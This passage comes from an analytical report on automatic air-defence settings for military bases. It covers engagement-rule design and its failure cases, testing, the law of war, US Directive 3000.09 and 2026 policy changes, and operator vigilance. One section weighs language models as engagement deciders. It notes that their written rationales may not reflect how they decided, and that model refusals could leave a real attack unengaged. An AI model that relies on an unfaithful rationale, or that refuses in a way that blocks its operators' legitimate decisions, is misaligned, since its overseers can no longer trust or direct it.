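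The Army's criteria also provide that an aircraft *may* be declared hostile, which leaves the final decision to whoever has the authority to identify it. That person can decline even when an aircraft meets the criteria, for example because the tower has just called about a lost student pilot. An automatic rule built from the same criteria removes that discretion, since any aircraft that meets them will be declared hostile.

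Proportionality is even harder to turn into a setting. A no-fire sector reflects someone's judgement, made from a map, about where civilians usually are. The designers could add a limit on the number of people at risk below an interception, but the radar doesn't count people, so the system would need an estimate from elsewhere. A census figure would be wrong when an event such as a fair draws a crowd.

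Rules for ballistic missiles are easy to turn into machine settings. The Army recommends basing these rules on trajectory because hardly anything else flies that way, so trajectory identifies the missiles almost exactly.

### One rule and four aircraft

A commander might try to protect a base from attack drones with the following invented rule. The system engages a track automatically if all of these hold:

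- it is inside the engagement zone
- it is flying at 30 to 80 metres a second
- it is below 1,000 metres
- it gives no valid military IFF reply
- it is outside the corridor that friendly drones use on their return

Every condition seems sensible. The speed limits exclude most birds and all jets at cruising speed, the height limit excludes airliners passing overhead, and the last two conditions protect friendly forces. The table applies the rule to four aircraft, all inside the zone.

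| Aircraft | Speed | Height | Valid IFF reply | In corridor | What the rule does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking drone | 50 m/s | 300 m | No | No | Engage | Engage |
| Friendly drone with a failed transponder | 45 m/s | 400 m | No | No | Engage | Hold fire |
| Light civil aircraft | 55 m/s | 600 m | No | No | Engage | Hold fire |
| Hostile drone | 50 m/s | 300 m | No | Yes | Hold fire | Engage |

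The rule gives the right result only for the attacking drone. It produces two wrongful engagements and a missed attack, even though the radar is accurate and the software works as designed.

Adjusting the limits won't help much. The answers to all five questions are the same for the first three aircraft, so any rule based on those answers has to treat them alike. The commander could lower the speed limit to 52 metres a second to spare the light aircraft, but light aircraft also fly at 50, and attack drones also fly at 55. To tell them apart, the system needs information it doesn't yet have.

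The number of conditions also makes the rule look stricter than it is. None of them is positive evidence that the aircraft is hostile. Whatever the base's official status, the commander has in effect ordered weapons free inside the zone. Anything there at the right speed and height is a target unless it is in the corridor or proves itself friendly.

Sharp limits also cause trouble at their edges. The fast drone in the earlier examples, at 150 metres a second, is outside the rule altogether. A drone flying at exactly 80 will seem to be above the limit on some radar updates and below it on others, because every measurement has some error. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, the drone meets the condition half the time, and the system may start and cancel an engagement several times. Designers can require three qualifying updates in a row, but this takes time, and any given set of three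 would miss this drone seven times out of eight. They can instead let a track qualify at 80 metres a second and drop it only above 85. This stops most of the switching, but it also allows engagement of some aircraft flying faster than the limit.

### Repairs and what they cost

The system can protect a friendly drone whose transponder has failed by keeping a friendly label, assigned at launch or when the transponder last worked, for as long as the drone's track is unbroken. If that track crosses an attacker's and the system swaps the two, the attacker gets the friendly label. An operator who knows the transponder has failed can protect the drone with an order like "engage hold", but has to find the right track first.

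Many light aircraft carry civil transponders, so the commander could make the system hold fire on any aircraft that gives a civil reply. Gliders and older aircraft without transponders would still be at risk. Civil replies are also weaker proof of identity because they lack the encryption that makes military replies hard to imitate. Having a person review aircraft that give civil replies would be safer than exempting them, but it would leave less time to decide.

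A camera adds information about the object itself. In the invented figures from the drafter's choices above, a camera recognises 80 per cent of attack drones and mistakes 2 per cent of harmless aircraft for them. Suppose that without a camera the system would fire at 50 attack drones and one light aircraft over some period. Requiring a camera match as well reduces this to an average of 40 drones and 0.02 light aircraft. The commander gives up shots at ten drones to save almost one aircraft, which is worthwhile if shooting down the aircraft would do more harm than letting about ten drones through. The camera protects the friendly drone much less, particularly if the enemy flies the same model.

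The corridor needs a timetable. If six friendly drones return each day and the corridor opens for ten minutes for each, it is open for one hour in 24 and no longer shelters a hostile drone during the other 23. But friendly drones may return early or late. If one in ten misses its window and one in 20 has a failed transponder, both will happen to the same drone about 0.03 times a day, or roughly once a month. That figure assumes that the two problems are unrelated. Battle damage can cause both, so the real figure would probably be higher during fighting, when the base is most likely to be using automatic fire.

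Together, these repairs to the rules limit the system more than any one of them seems to. Suppose a drafter adds four conditions for firing, each of which would by itself let the system engage 95 per cent of the attackers it could engage before. If the conditions are independent, the system can engage only 81 per cent once all four apply. Someone reviewing the conditions one at a time would miss this combined loss of nearly a fifth.

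The commander can also add a third result, so that the system engages clear threats, ignores clearly harmless tracks and refers the rest to a person. This is the most useful fix when few tracks arrive together. In a raid, though, one person can't check every referral in time, and somebody still has to decide what happens to the referrals that go unchecked.

### Who may change a setting

Authority over the settings is separate from the ordinary chain of command. Under the U.S. Army's manual, Army officers command the batteries, but an area air defence commander, usually an officer responsible for the joint force's air operations, controls their fire. The joint force commander approves the rules of engagement for the theatre. The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, then declares the weapons control status. For short-range weapons such as C-RAM, commanders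 delegate the decision to fire to the lowest level the rules allow, because a rocket would land before a request could pass through several headquarters.

Loosening a firing setting should require more authority than tightening it. The Army has a similar rule for air defence warnings, which subordinate commanders can raise for their own area but not lower. A battery commander could close an automatic zone or add a protected corridor on the spot, but would need approval to enlarge the zone or remove the corridor. An over-cautious battery can weaken the defence, so its commander should report added restrictions to headquarters too.

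Before a system reaches a base, manufacturers and procurement offices make some choices that crews can't change, including which conditions the software can test. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that those choices should be open to review before the government awards a contract. That would help, because the people drafting the rules can't exempt aircraft that send civil transponder replies if the system doesn't receive those replies.

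### Testing settings before use

The simplest test is to replay recorded air traffic and see what the proposed settings would have engaged. Suppose the base has recorded 30 days of harmless traffic at 200 flights a day, and the settings would have engaged none of those 6,000 flights. This is encouraging, but it does not rule out a fairly high error rate. With no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 2,000. At that rate, the base could still face a wrongful engagement every ten days.

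The base would need about three years of recordings without an error to support a claim of fewer than one error a year at that confidence. Even that may not be enough, because the same scheduled flight recorded on 100 mornings does not amount to 100 independent trials.

Ordinary recordings also contain few of the cases that matter most. Testers can create some of them by deleting the IFF replies from real friendly tracks and moving some returns outside the corridor. If the system then engages nearly every altered track, its settings depend almost entirely on one radio in each aircraft. Testers also need simulated attackers to measure missed attacks, because a rule that never triggers an engagement will pass every test on harmless traffic.

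Conflicts between rules are harder to spot by reading them. Sanders (2009), in *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, provides an example, apparently by accident. Sanders proposed software that would apply rules of engagement to incoming ballistic missiles, with people left only to override it. The proposed policies included the following:

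- Shoot if three sources have provided data for an intercept.
- Shoot with two sources if an authorised operator has approved the shortfall.
- Shoot if the system has the missile's coordinates, time, speed and type.
- Shoot if someone has refreshed the database within the past 10 days.
- Shoot if the calculated chance of success is at least 80 per cent.

Sanders describes the policies as constraints, so the system presumably had to satisfy every applicable one before firing. But each begins with "shoot if", and a computer could treat any one of them as sufficient. It would then fire just because its database was up to date. The sample rules in the thesis conflict in this way. If there are only two sources, no operator has approved the shortfall, and the system has full tracking data, one rule gives "don't shoot" and another gives "shoot". Rewriting every line as "don't shoot unless" would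 remove the contradiction.

Software can find many such conflicts by testing every combination of conditions. The sample rule for the base has five yes-or-no conditions, which give 32 combinations, only one of which leads to fire. Twenty conditions give about a million combinations, far too many for a review board to check but easy for a computer. The board also needs to understand how the statements work together. Montgomery reports, partly from an interview with a former air defence instructor, that Aegis operators often lacked this understanding and trusted the automatic modes less as a result. This is weak evidence about the whole fleet, but some confusion would be unsurprising, since even 30 statements make 435 pairs.

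A common solution is to let any order to hold fire override any order to engage. This protects friendly forces when someone forgets to add an exception to an order to engage. But if someone forgets to remove a no-fire corridor, it can disable part of the defence without triggering an alarm.

### Expiry and logs

Settings need end times because the facts behind them change. Sanders's 10-day limit for the database falls to one or two days in a fast-moving campaign. For a local drone corridor, even a day may be too long. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires systems to complete engagements within the period and area that commanders and operators intended. If a system cannot do so, it must end the engagement or request more input from an operator.

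Using the same expiry rule for permissions to fire and protections for friendly aircraft would be dangerous. If permission for automatic fire lapses at midnight, the system goes back to requiring human approval, and the main risk is a missed attack. If a friendly corridor lapses while automatic fire continues, the system may shoot at the next friendly drone to return. Permission to fire should therefore expire automatically, but a protection should end only when someone confirms that no friendly aircraft still needs it.

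Logs let people find out later which setting caused a result. Feldman and colleagues want weapon software to record its inputs so that investigators can trace its actions and recommendations back to them, because people will be able to analyse most machine-speed engagements only afterwards. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* argues that without such auditability, a commander can only watch. For preset rules, a useful log would include the exact version of the settings, who approved it and when, and the measured values on each track. It should also include tracks that the system did not engage. If a hostile drone gets through, investigators need to see, for example, that it met four of the five conditions and that the corridor condition prevented the shot.

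### Software that reasons about the rules

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggested in the late 2000s that robots could carry an "ethical governor", software between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It would permit fire only if at least one rule required the attack and none prohibited it, and it would also weigh the expected harm to civilians. Arkin's group demonstrated the idea in simulation.

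The governor has a clear advantage over separate if-then statements because a prohibition always takes precedence and designers can check the logic. But it relies on other parts of the system to identify the target and the people near it, so it can't correct a classifier's mistake.

Other researchers of the period worked on making the rules easier to maintain. *Combat System Application of Change‐Tolerant Technology* (2008) examined a "rules engine" for two Navy combat systems. A rules engine keeps decision rules separate from the rest of the program, so that a change to one has less effect on the other. Sanders combined a rules engine with an ontology, a formal list of a field's terms and the relations between them, so that "sensor" or "threat" would mean the same thing throughout the system. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman,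 2020) later examined ontologies for orders to unmanned vehicles.

Sanders also recognised that politicians and officers would write most of the rules, and wanted them to be able to enter something close to ordinary English, which software would translate. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper about AI agents in general, argues that large language models can apply rules in natural language without translation into code and can produce a written account of which rules they used. Applying the wording directly would help with a term such as "reasonable certainty", which drafters otherwise have to reduce to a number. The account could go into the log, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so an investigator couldn't rely on it as they would on a record of which condition failed.

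The test results so far are a poor basis for giving such a model control of a weapon. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models with questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. It found large differences between models and what it calls systematic failures. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models on how well they complied with the law of armed conflict in 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 92 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on modest local equipment, scored 31 per cent. This gap matters for a base that may lose its outside connections and have to rely on a model it can run itself.

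Even the best score, 92 per cent, is low for this purpose. If a model had a 92 per cent chance of handling each decision lawfully, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 19 per cent chance of handling 20 in a row lawfully. Its actual rate on radar tracks could differ, because the score comes from varied scenarios and many tracks would be easier. Newer models may also do better. But a base would need evidence of a much lower error rate, measured on its own kind of traffic, before it could rely on a model.

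A model's willingness to refuse military questions can't replace that evidence. In *WARBENCH*, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3 per cent of prompts and scored 85 per cent on those it answered, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused less often and scored higher. Refusals can also be unsafe in air defence, because a system that needs the model's approval to fire won't engage a real attack if the model refuses.

Some of the questions have no agreed answer against which to score a model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes between whether models follow the law on targeting and how much civilian harm they tolerate. A better model might make fewer legal mistakes, but a government would still have to choose how much harm to accept.

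Language models look more promising for the work people do before an attack. A model could read a notice of a flying club's Saturday rally, propose a temporary corridor and point out which existing statements conflict with it. An officer would have hours to check the proposal, and the base could test it on recorded traffic before putting it into use. The benchmark scores don't show much about how well models would do this, but a mistake would reach the gun only if both checks missed it.

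## Getting the arrangement approved under law and policy

Even after a base has thoroughly tested its settings, it needs permission to use them. Lawyers must decide whether the weapon and its intended use are lawful. In the United States, officials must also decide whether the system can go through ordinary purchasing channels or needs approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior leaders.

### Defensive fire as an "attack"

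Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, defines an attack as violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A crew that shoots down an enemy drone is therefore carrying out an attack in the legal sense, and the ordinary limits on attacks apply. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it treats many of the protocol's rules as binding custom.

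Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sums up the main limits. Forces must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

Under the principle of distinction, an enemy attack drone is plainly a military target, but it is harder to establish that an object is such a drone. The protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Neither this duty nor the "reasonable certainty" standard in American rules of engagement sets a numerical threshold.

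What is feasible depends on the time available, and a crew with 12 seconds can't check much. But the duty also covers the planners, who write an automatic defence's settings weeks earlier. If they never asked the local flying club for its timetable, the base can't use the 12 seconds as an excuse. The protocol also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, so a supervisor needs a quick way to order "hold fire".

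Around a base, much of the civilian harm that planners must weigh under the proportionality rule would come from falling wreckage. If a drone is hit at a height of 300 metres, its pieces take about 8 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying at 50 metres a second, they can land anywhere from directly below to almost 400 metres further along its course.

Suppose the drone's route crosses a market 200 metres wide. Wreckage could fall on shoppers if the drone is hit anywhere from 400 metres before the market to its far edge. The planners might forbid interception along those 600 metres, which the drone covers in 12 seconds. They could decide differently if the drone was heading for a full barracks, and firing would probably reduce the harm to civilians if it was heading for the market itself. The same calculation helps with another duty in the protocol, which is to avoid, as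 far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas.

### Where an unmanned target makes the law easier

Mortar rounds and drones carry no people who could surrender or bail out, so a crew that has correctly identified one has fewer legal questions to answer. The table gives a simplified summary of the law in wartime.

| Object | Ground for firing | What could make firing unlawful |
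|---|---|---|
| Enemy rocket or mortar round | It is part of an attack | Excessive harm from interceptors or debris |
| Enemy attack drone | It is a military objective | The same, or firing without feasible checks on its identity |
| Enemy fighter with a pilot | It is a military objective | The same, or firing at the pilot after they bail out |
| Medical aircraft | Only if it has lost its protection, for example by joining an attack | Firing because it missed one radio call |
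| Airliner | Only if it has become a military objective | Treating silence or an odd course as proof of that |

Peacetime rules are stricter for aircraft with people in them. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but preserves their right of self-defence under the UN Charter. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because firing would sacrifice the innocent people aboard. The court did not object on that ground to shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one carrying only the attackers.

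Shooting at an unmanned target can still be a mistake, and it can endanger other aircraft. The Cipher Brief reports that in February 2026 border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, beside the Mexican border, used a Pentagon laser on what they thought were drug cartel drones but were actually metallic party balloons. The officers had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which soon afterwards temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. In November, federal agencies signed an agreement on countering drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

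### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. It doesn't have to publish the result, and no international body checks it.

The legal conclusion about a rifle seldom changes after its first review. An automatic gun is harder to review because the legality of its use depends heavily on its software and settings. For example, a gun whose settings can't distinguish light aircraft from drones could be lawful against mortar rounds over empty desert but unlawful beside an airfield. Reviewers therefore need error rates and a description of the surroundings as well as the gun's specifications. They can attach conditions to their approval, such as allowing automatic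 fire only when controllers have closed the airspace.

Software updates can make it unclear whether a weapon counts as new. If a gun built to stop mortar rounds receives an update that lets it engage drones, the risk to aircraft changes even though the barrel and ammunition stay the same. American policy addresses this more explicitly than Article 36. The Department of Defense requires legal reviews under both domestic and international law when it acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

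### Who answers for a mistake

A gun can't commit a crime, so responsibility for a wrongful engagement has to rest with people or with the state. An operator who deliberately lets the system fire at an airliner may be guilty of a war crime, but one who makes an honest mistake in 12 seconds probably isn't, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge.

Commanders can also be responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they had information that should have alerted them and did not take feasible steps to prevent the crimes. This rule works poorly for automatic fire because, if the software picks the wrong target and nobody intended or foresaw it, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Anews reports that the UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability before the November 2026 treaty conference.

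Existing law covers part of the accountability gap. A commander who knows that the detector wrongly flags 1 friendly aircraft in 100, and leaves automatic fire on during a quiet night, has made a decision that a court can examine. Military law can also punish negligence that falls short of a war crime, and a state that breaks the law of armed conflict may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. These legal routes all depend on evidence of who knew what, so the log of settings and approvals matters legally as well as technically.

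### Directive 3000.09, step by step

American approval of an automatic defence depends mainly on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to the design of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The directive doesn't specify when a person has to exercise that judgment. An officer who approves each shot could satisfy the standard. In principle, a board that spends a week writing the settings and an operator who can stop the gun could together satisfy it too. Just Security also interprets the standard as not requiring constant control by an operator.

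The 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop, and the phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in it. People still think it requires one, partly because officials describe American practice that way. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That may be what commanders order. The official also said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Phalanx unless "AI" excludes older software that follows preset rules.

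For a new base defence, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The service that wants the weapon determines whether it has any mode in which it can select and engage targets by itself. If it has none, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.
2. If it has such a mode, the service checks whether its intended use fits an exemption. The one for bases covers operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets, for local defence of an installation with people in it, against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks".
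3. If the use is exempt, the service documents that finding before formal development and again before fielding, and seeks approval through the ordinary purchasing system.
4. If it isn't exempt, three senior officials must approve it before development. Two of them, with a different third colleague, must approve it again before fielding.
5. On either route, the weapon needs a legal review, realistic testing and trained operators. The service must also watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more tests.

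The exemption at step 2 covers most of the defences described so far. The table shows cases where its coverage is less clear. The answers there come from a plain reading of the text, not from Pentagon rulings.

| What the system would do without approval for each shot | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot at drones and rockets attacking a staffed base, while an operator can stop it | No | This is the standard exempt case |
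| Do the same with no operator able to stop it | Yes | It is no longer operator-supervised |
| Shoot at a drone that is only filming | Probably | Filming is not an attack |
| Jam that drone without causing lethal or physical effects | No | A separate exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |
| Shoot at drones attacking an unstaffed radar site | Yes | The base exemption requires personnel |
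| Shoot at people climbing the fence | Yes | People are not materiel |

The directive defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation". In the earlier example, twenty drones arriving together would surely count as a saturation attack, since one person could check only six of them. A single slow drone that leaves the crew 65 seconds might not be time-critical. The directive leaves unclear whether the crew of a weapon exempted because of the raid may keep it in automatic mode for the lone drone.

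The wording also does not limit the exemption to airborne targets. A supervised gun that fired automatically at trucks racing towards the gate could arguably qualify, since a truck is materiel even when it has a driver. Such trucks seem very different from mortar rounds, for which the case for automatic fire is strongest. The directive would still require a legal review of the gun, but the senior officials might never see the proposal.

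Much therefore depends on who decides that a weapon is exempt. A Pentagon working group can advise, but only when a service or agency asks it to. The directive does not require anyone outside the organisation that wants the weapon to confirm the finding. However, regional commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon for a purpose outside the exemption. A base that turned its anti-drone gun on people at the fence without that approval would breach the directive, even if the gun needed no new software to do it.

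### What the senior officials check

The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review the system before development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", which would include passing aircraft, and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also check that a scheme is in place to monitor changes in the system's surroundings, data and use.

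An exempt defence does not go through this review but must still be tested and monitored. The exemption is reasonable for a gun that fires at mortar rounds, because the gun's errors are few and familiar. It makes less sense for a new drone classifier on a base with its own runway, because the senior officials would examine the risks it poses to non-targets.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only that review and its checklist, so the services apparently must still conduct their separate legal reviews.

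An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides some evidence on whether developers follow related guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten positions by February.

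Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage or were not weapons. The answers about monitoring are still a concern for base defence, because drone detectors often perform worse in new surroundings. A base that doesn't monitor its detector may discover the problem only after a wrongful engagement or a missed attack.

### The 2012 and 2023 texts

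The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The standard of human judgement is the same in both versions. The main differences for defensive systems are these:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for weapons that a person can stop | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| What exempt defences may select | Targets other than people | Materiel |
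| What they may defend | Crewed bases and platforms | The same, also over a network from another site, plus deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No equivalent rule |
| AI | No separate rules | Must follow the department's AI ethics principles |

The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared, used the phrase "a human operator", while the 2023 version uses only "an operator". The newer text still defines an operator as a person, so a second computer watching the first would not count as supervision.

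An official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change" in a Pentagon news release. That fairly describes the basic standard, but the network wording matters for bases. A launcher can now qualify for the exemption while standing some distance from the base it protects, and its operator may be somewhere else. If the connection between launcher and operator fails, the operator may be unable to stop the launcher, in which case the weapon no longer works in the way that qualified it for the exemption.

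### American policy in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV quotes it as saying that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This prediction appears in a chapter on the future and doesn't change the approval rules, which are in a directive. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools they use.

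The White House then ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 in a June memorandum. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the 90-day deadline fell on 3 September. No revised text was public in early December. The 2023 version remains the policy until the Pentagon replaces it.

The memorandum requires an annual review of the directive and gives some indication of what changes to expect. It calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who could switch off a gun only after it had hit a helicopter would meet that test but not the directive's definition of operator supervision. If the revised directive adopted the looser wording, a base could call a system supervised even if nobody could stop it in time to prevent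 such a hit.

*Defining Autonomy* recommends that the revision treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would be an improvement for air defence, where a mistake in the identification software can send a working missile at the wrong aircraft. Just Security proposes a smaller change, which is to define "specific target group" more clearly. Its example is a tank formation that scatters after someone has approved an attack on it. Drones in a raid can scatter too, and the present text doesn't make clear whether the approval would still cover each of them.

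The year's most direct changes to base defence concern the speed of approval. In December 2025, the Pentagon had already replaced about ten older memos on drones over the United States with one policy, which emphasises commanders' discretion to act, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone systems into use faster. ExecutiveGov describes its main rules:

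- Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use case unless a material change creates new risk.
- Officials should grant interim or conditional approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk.
- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.
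- If an approving official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office.

*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force will also keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments. These instructions were updated by the November memo that has officials log delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". Vincent reports that under the memo's corrected copy, dated 5 November, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. An earlier copy had named a deputy general counsel for that role.

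These memos correct an imbalance. An official who delayed a request for six months used to bear little of the risk, while the base went without a defence and any attack that got through as a result was hard to trace to the delay. But the published rules may now push officials too far towards approval. An official who refuses must sign an explanation, while the published accounts mention no similar duty for one who approves a system that later fires at the wrong aircraft. Approvals should also require a signed explanation, stating which tests the official relied on and where they took place.

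Reusing reviews is sensible if "the same use case" includes the same surroundings. The thermal drone detectors described earlier gave far more false alerts on unfamiliar footage. If one base has cleared such a detector in open desert, another base beside a busy airport should treat the airport as a material change and test again. The 10-day limit is less worrying because it starts only when the lawyers have their information, and ten days is enough to read a good test report, even though it is too short to produce one.

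The September memo doesn't loosen the rules on when a crew may fire. Existing policies on operational use still apply, including those under the statute on drones over domestic bases, according to a Pentagon release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems. The command will probably send more systems through the approval process.

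NDTV reports that the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because the company insisted that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in October 2026 Anthropic was asking a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

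### Britain and the Red Cross

Britain's position resembles the American one. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. An automatic ship gun with preset limits can therefore comply even if nobody approves individual shots.

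The ministry also wrote that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. That promise rules out less than it seems to, because setting limits counts as human involvement. The government had no working definition of autonomous weapons, and a House of Lords committee urged it to adopt one in *Proceed with Caution* (2023). Without a definition, an outsider can't tell whether an automatic base defence falls outside the promise because of its supervisor, its settings or its purpose.

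The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Most base defences would be restricted rather than prohibited, because they aim at objects.

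In 2021 the ICRC set out restrictions that states could place on autonomous weapons. States could confine them to targets that are military by nature, limit where and for how long they operate, keep them away from civilians, and require a person who can step in and switch them off in time. A C-RAM gun on a remote base could meet all of these, but a counter-drone system on a base beside a town would struggle to meet the restriction on civilians, however well it identified drones. Applying that restriction strictly could leave both the town and the base less protected, so a treaty would need to allow for defences whose main effect is to save civilians.

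### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a new rule. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

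The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a treaty, and pointed to a call by 163 states at the UN General Assembly the month before. Both reactions are fair, since the experts must now produce a text and not only discuss one, but any country that blocked a binding treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

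The conference did not settle the status of defensive systems. Anews describes the weapons at issue as those that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode fit that description. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, wants a ban on weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrictions on other autonomous systems. A gun that fires at incoming shells could remain legal under that proposal if it met the control requirement, which is itself disputed.

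A ban on targeting people would not affect most base defences. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could affect them more, depending on how the experts define "unpredictable". A gun that fires at anything on a mortar round's path is easy to predict, but a drone classifier that works at one base may mistake aircraft for drones at the next. A government that wanted to keep such a classifier would need test results from each place where it planned to use it.

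## Supervising the system during a watch

A sergeant at a console has to exercise the human control that laws and directives may require, often in the middle of the night. Most of a watch is uneventful. The sergeant follows scheduled flights, answers the radio and checks that the radars are working, but may then have a minute or less to deal with a raid. People tend to fail at each part of the job in a different way.

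| Part of the job | Example | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a picture of the airspace | Know that a patrol is due back from the north | Attention drifts after a long quiet period |
| Know the system's mode and health | Notice that the gun is still on automatic after a raid | The operator loses track of what the machine is doing |
| Notice a wrong classification | See that a "drone" is flying the helicopter route | The operator accepts the label |
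| Decide | Choose which of two doubtful tracks to check | There are too many tracks, or the operator no longer believes the alarms |
| Stop the fire in time | Order "hold fire" before the missile arrives | The operator finds the right track too late |

### Long quiet periods

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, can fall within half an hour. The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured this in the 1940s, after British radar operators hunting submarines missed echoes. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of these double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, with little change after that.

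An alarm helps with objects that the software detects, but it can make people more likely to miss the others, because they search less for themselves. An error of omission occurs when someone misses an event because the automation gave no warning. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured these errors in 80 students who used a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond.

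In a little over an hour, the aid failed to report six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges and map, which they could check, were always right.

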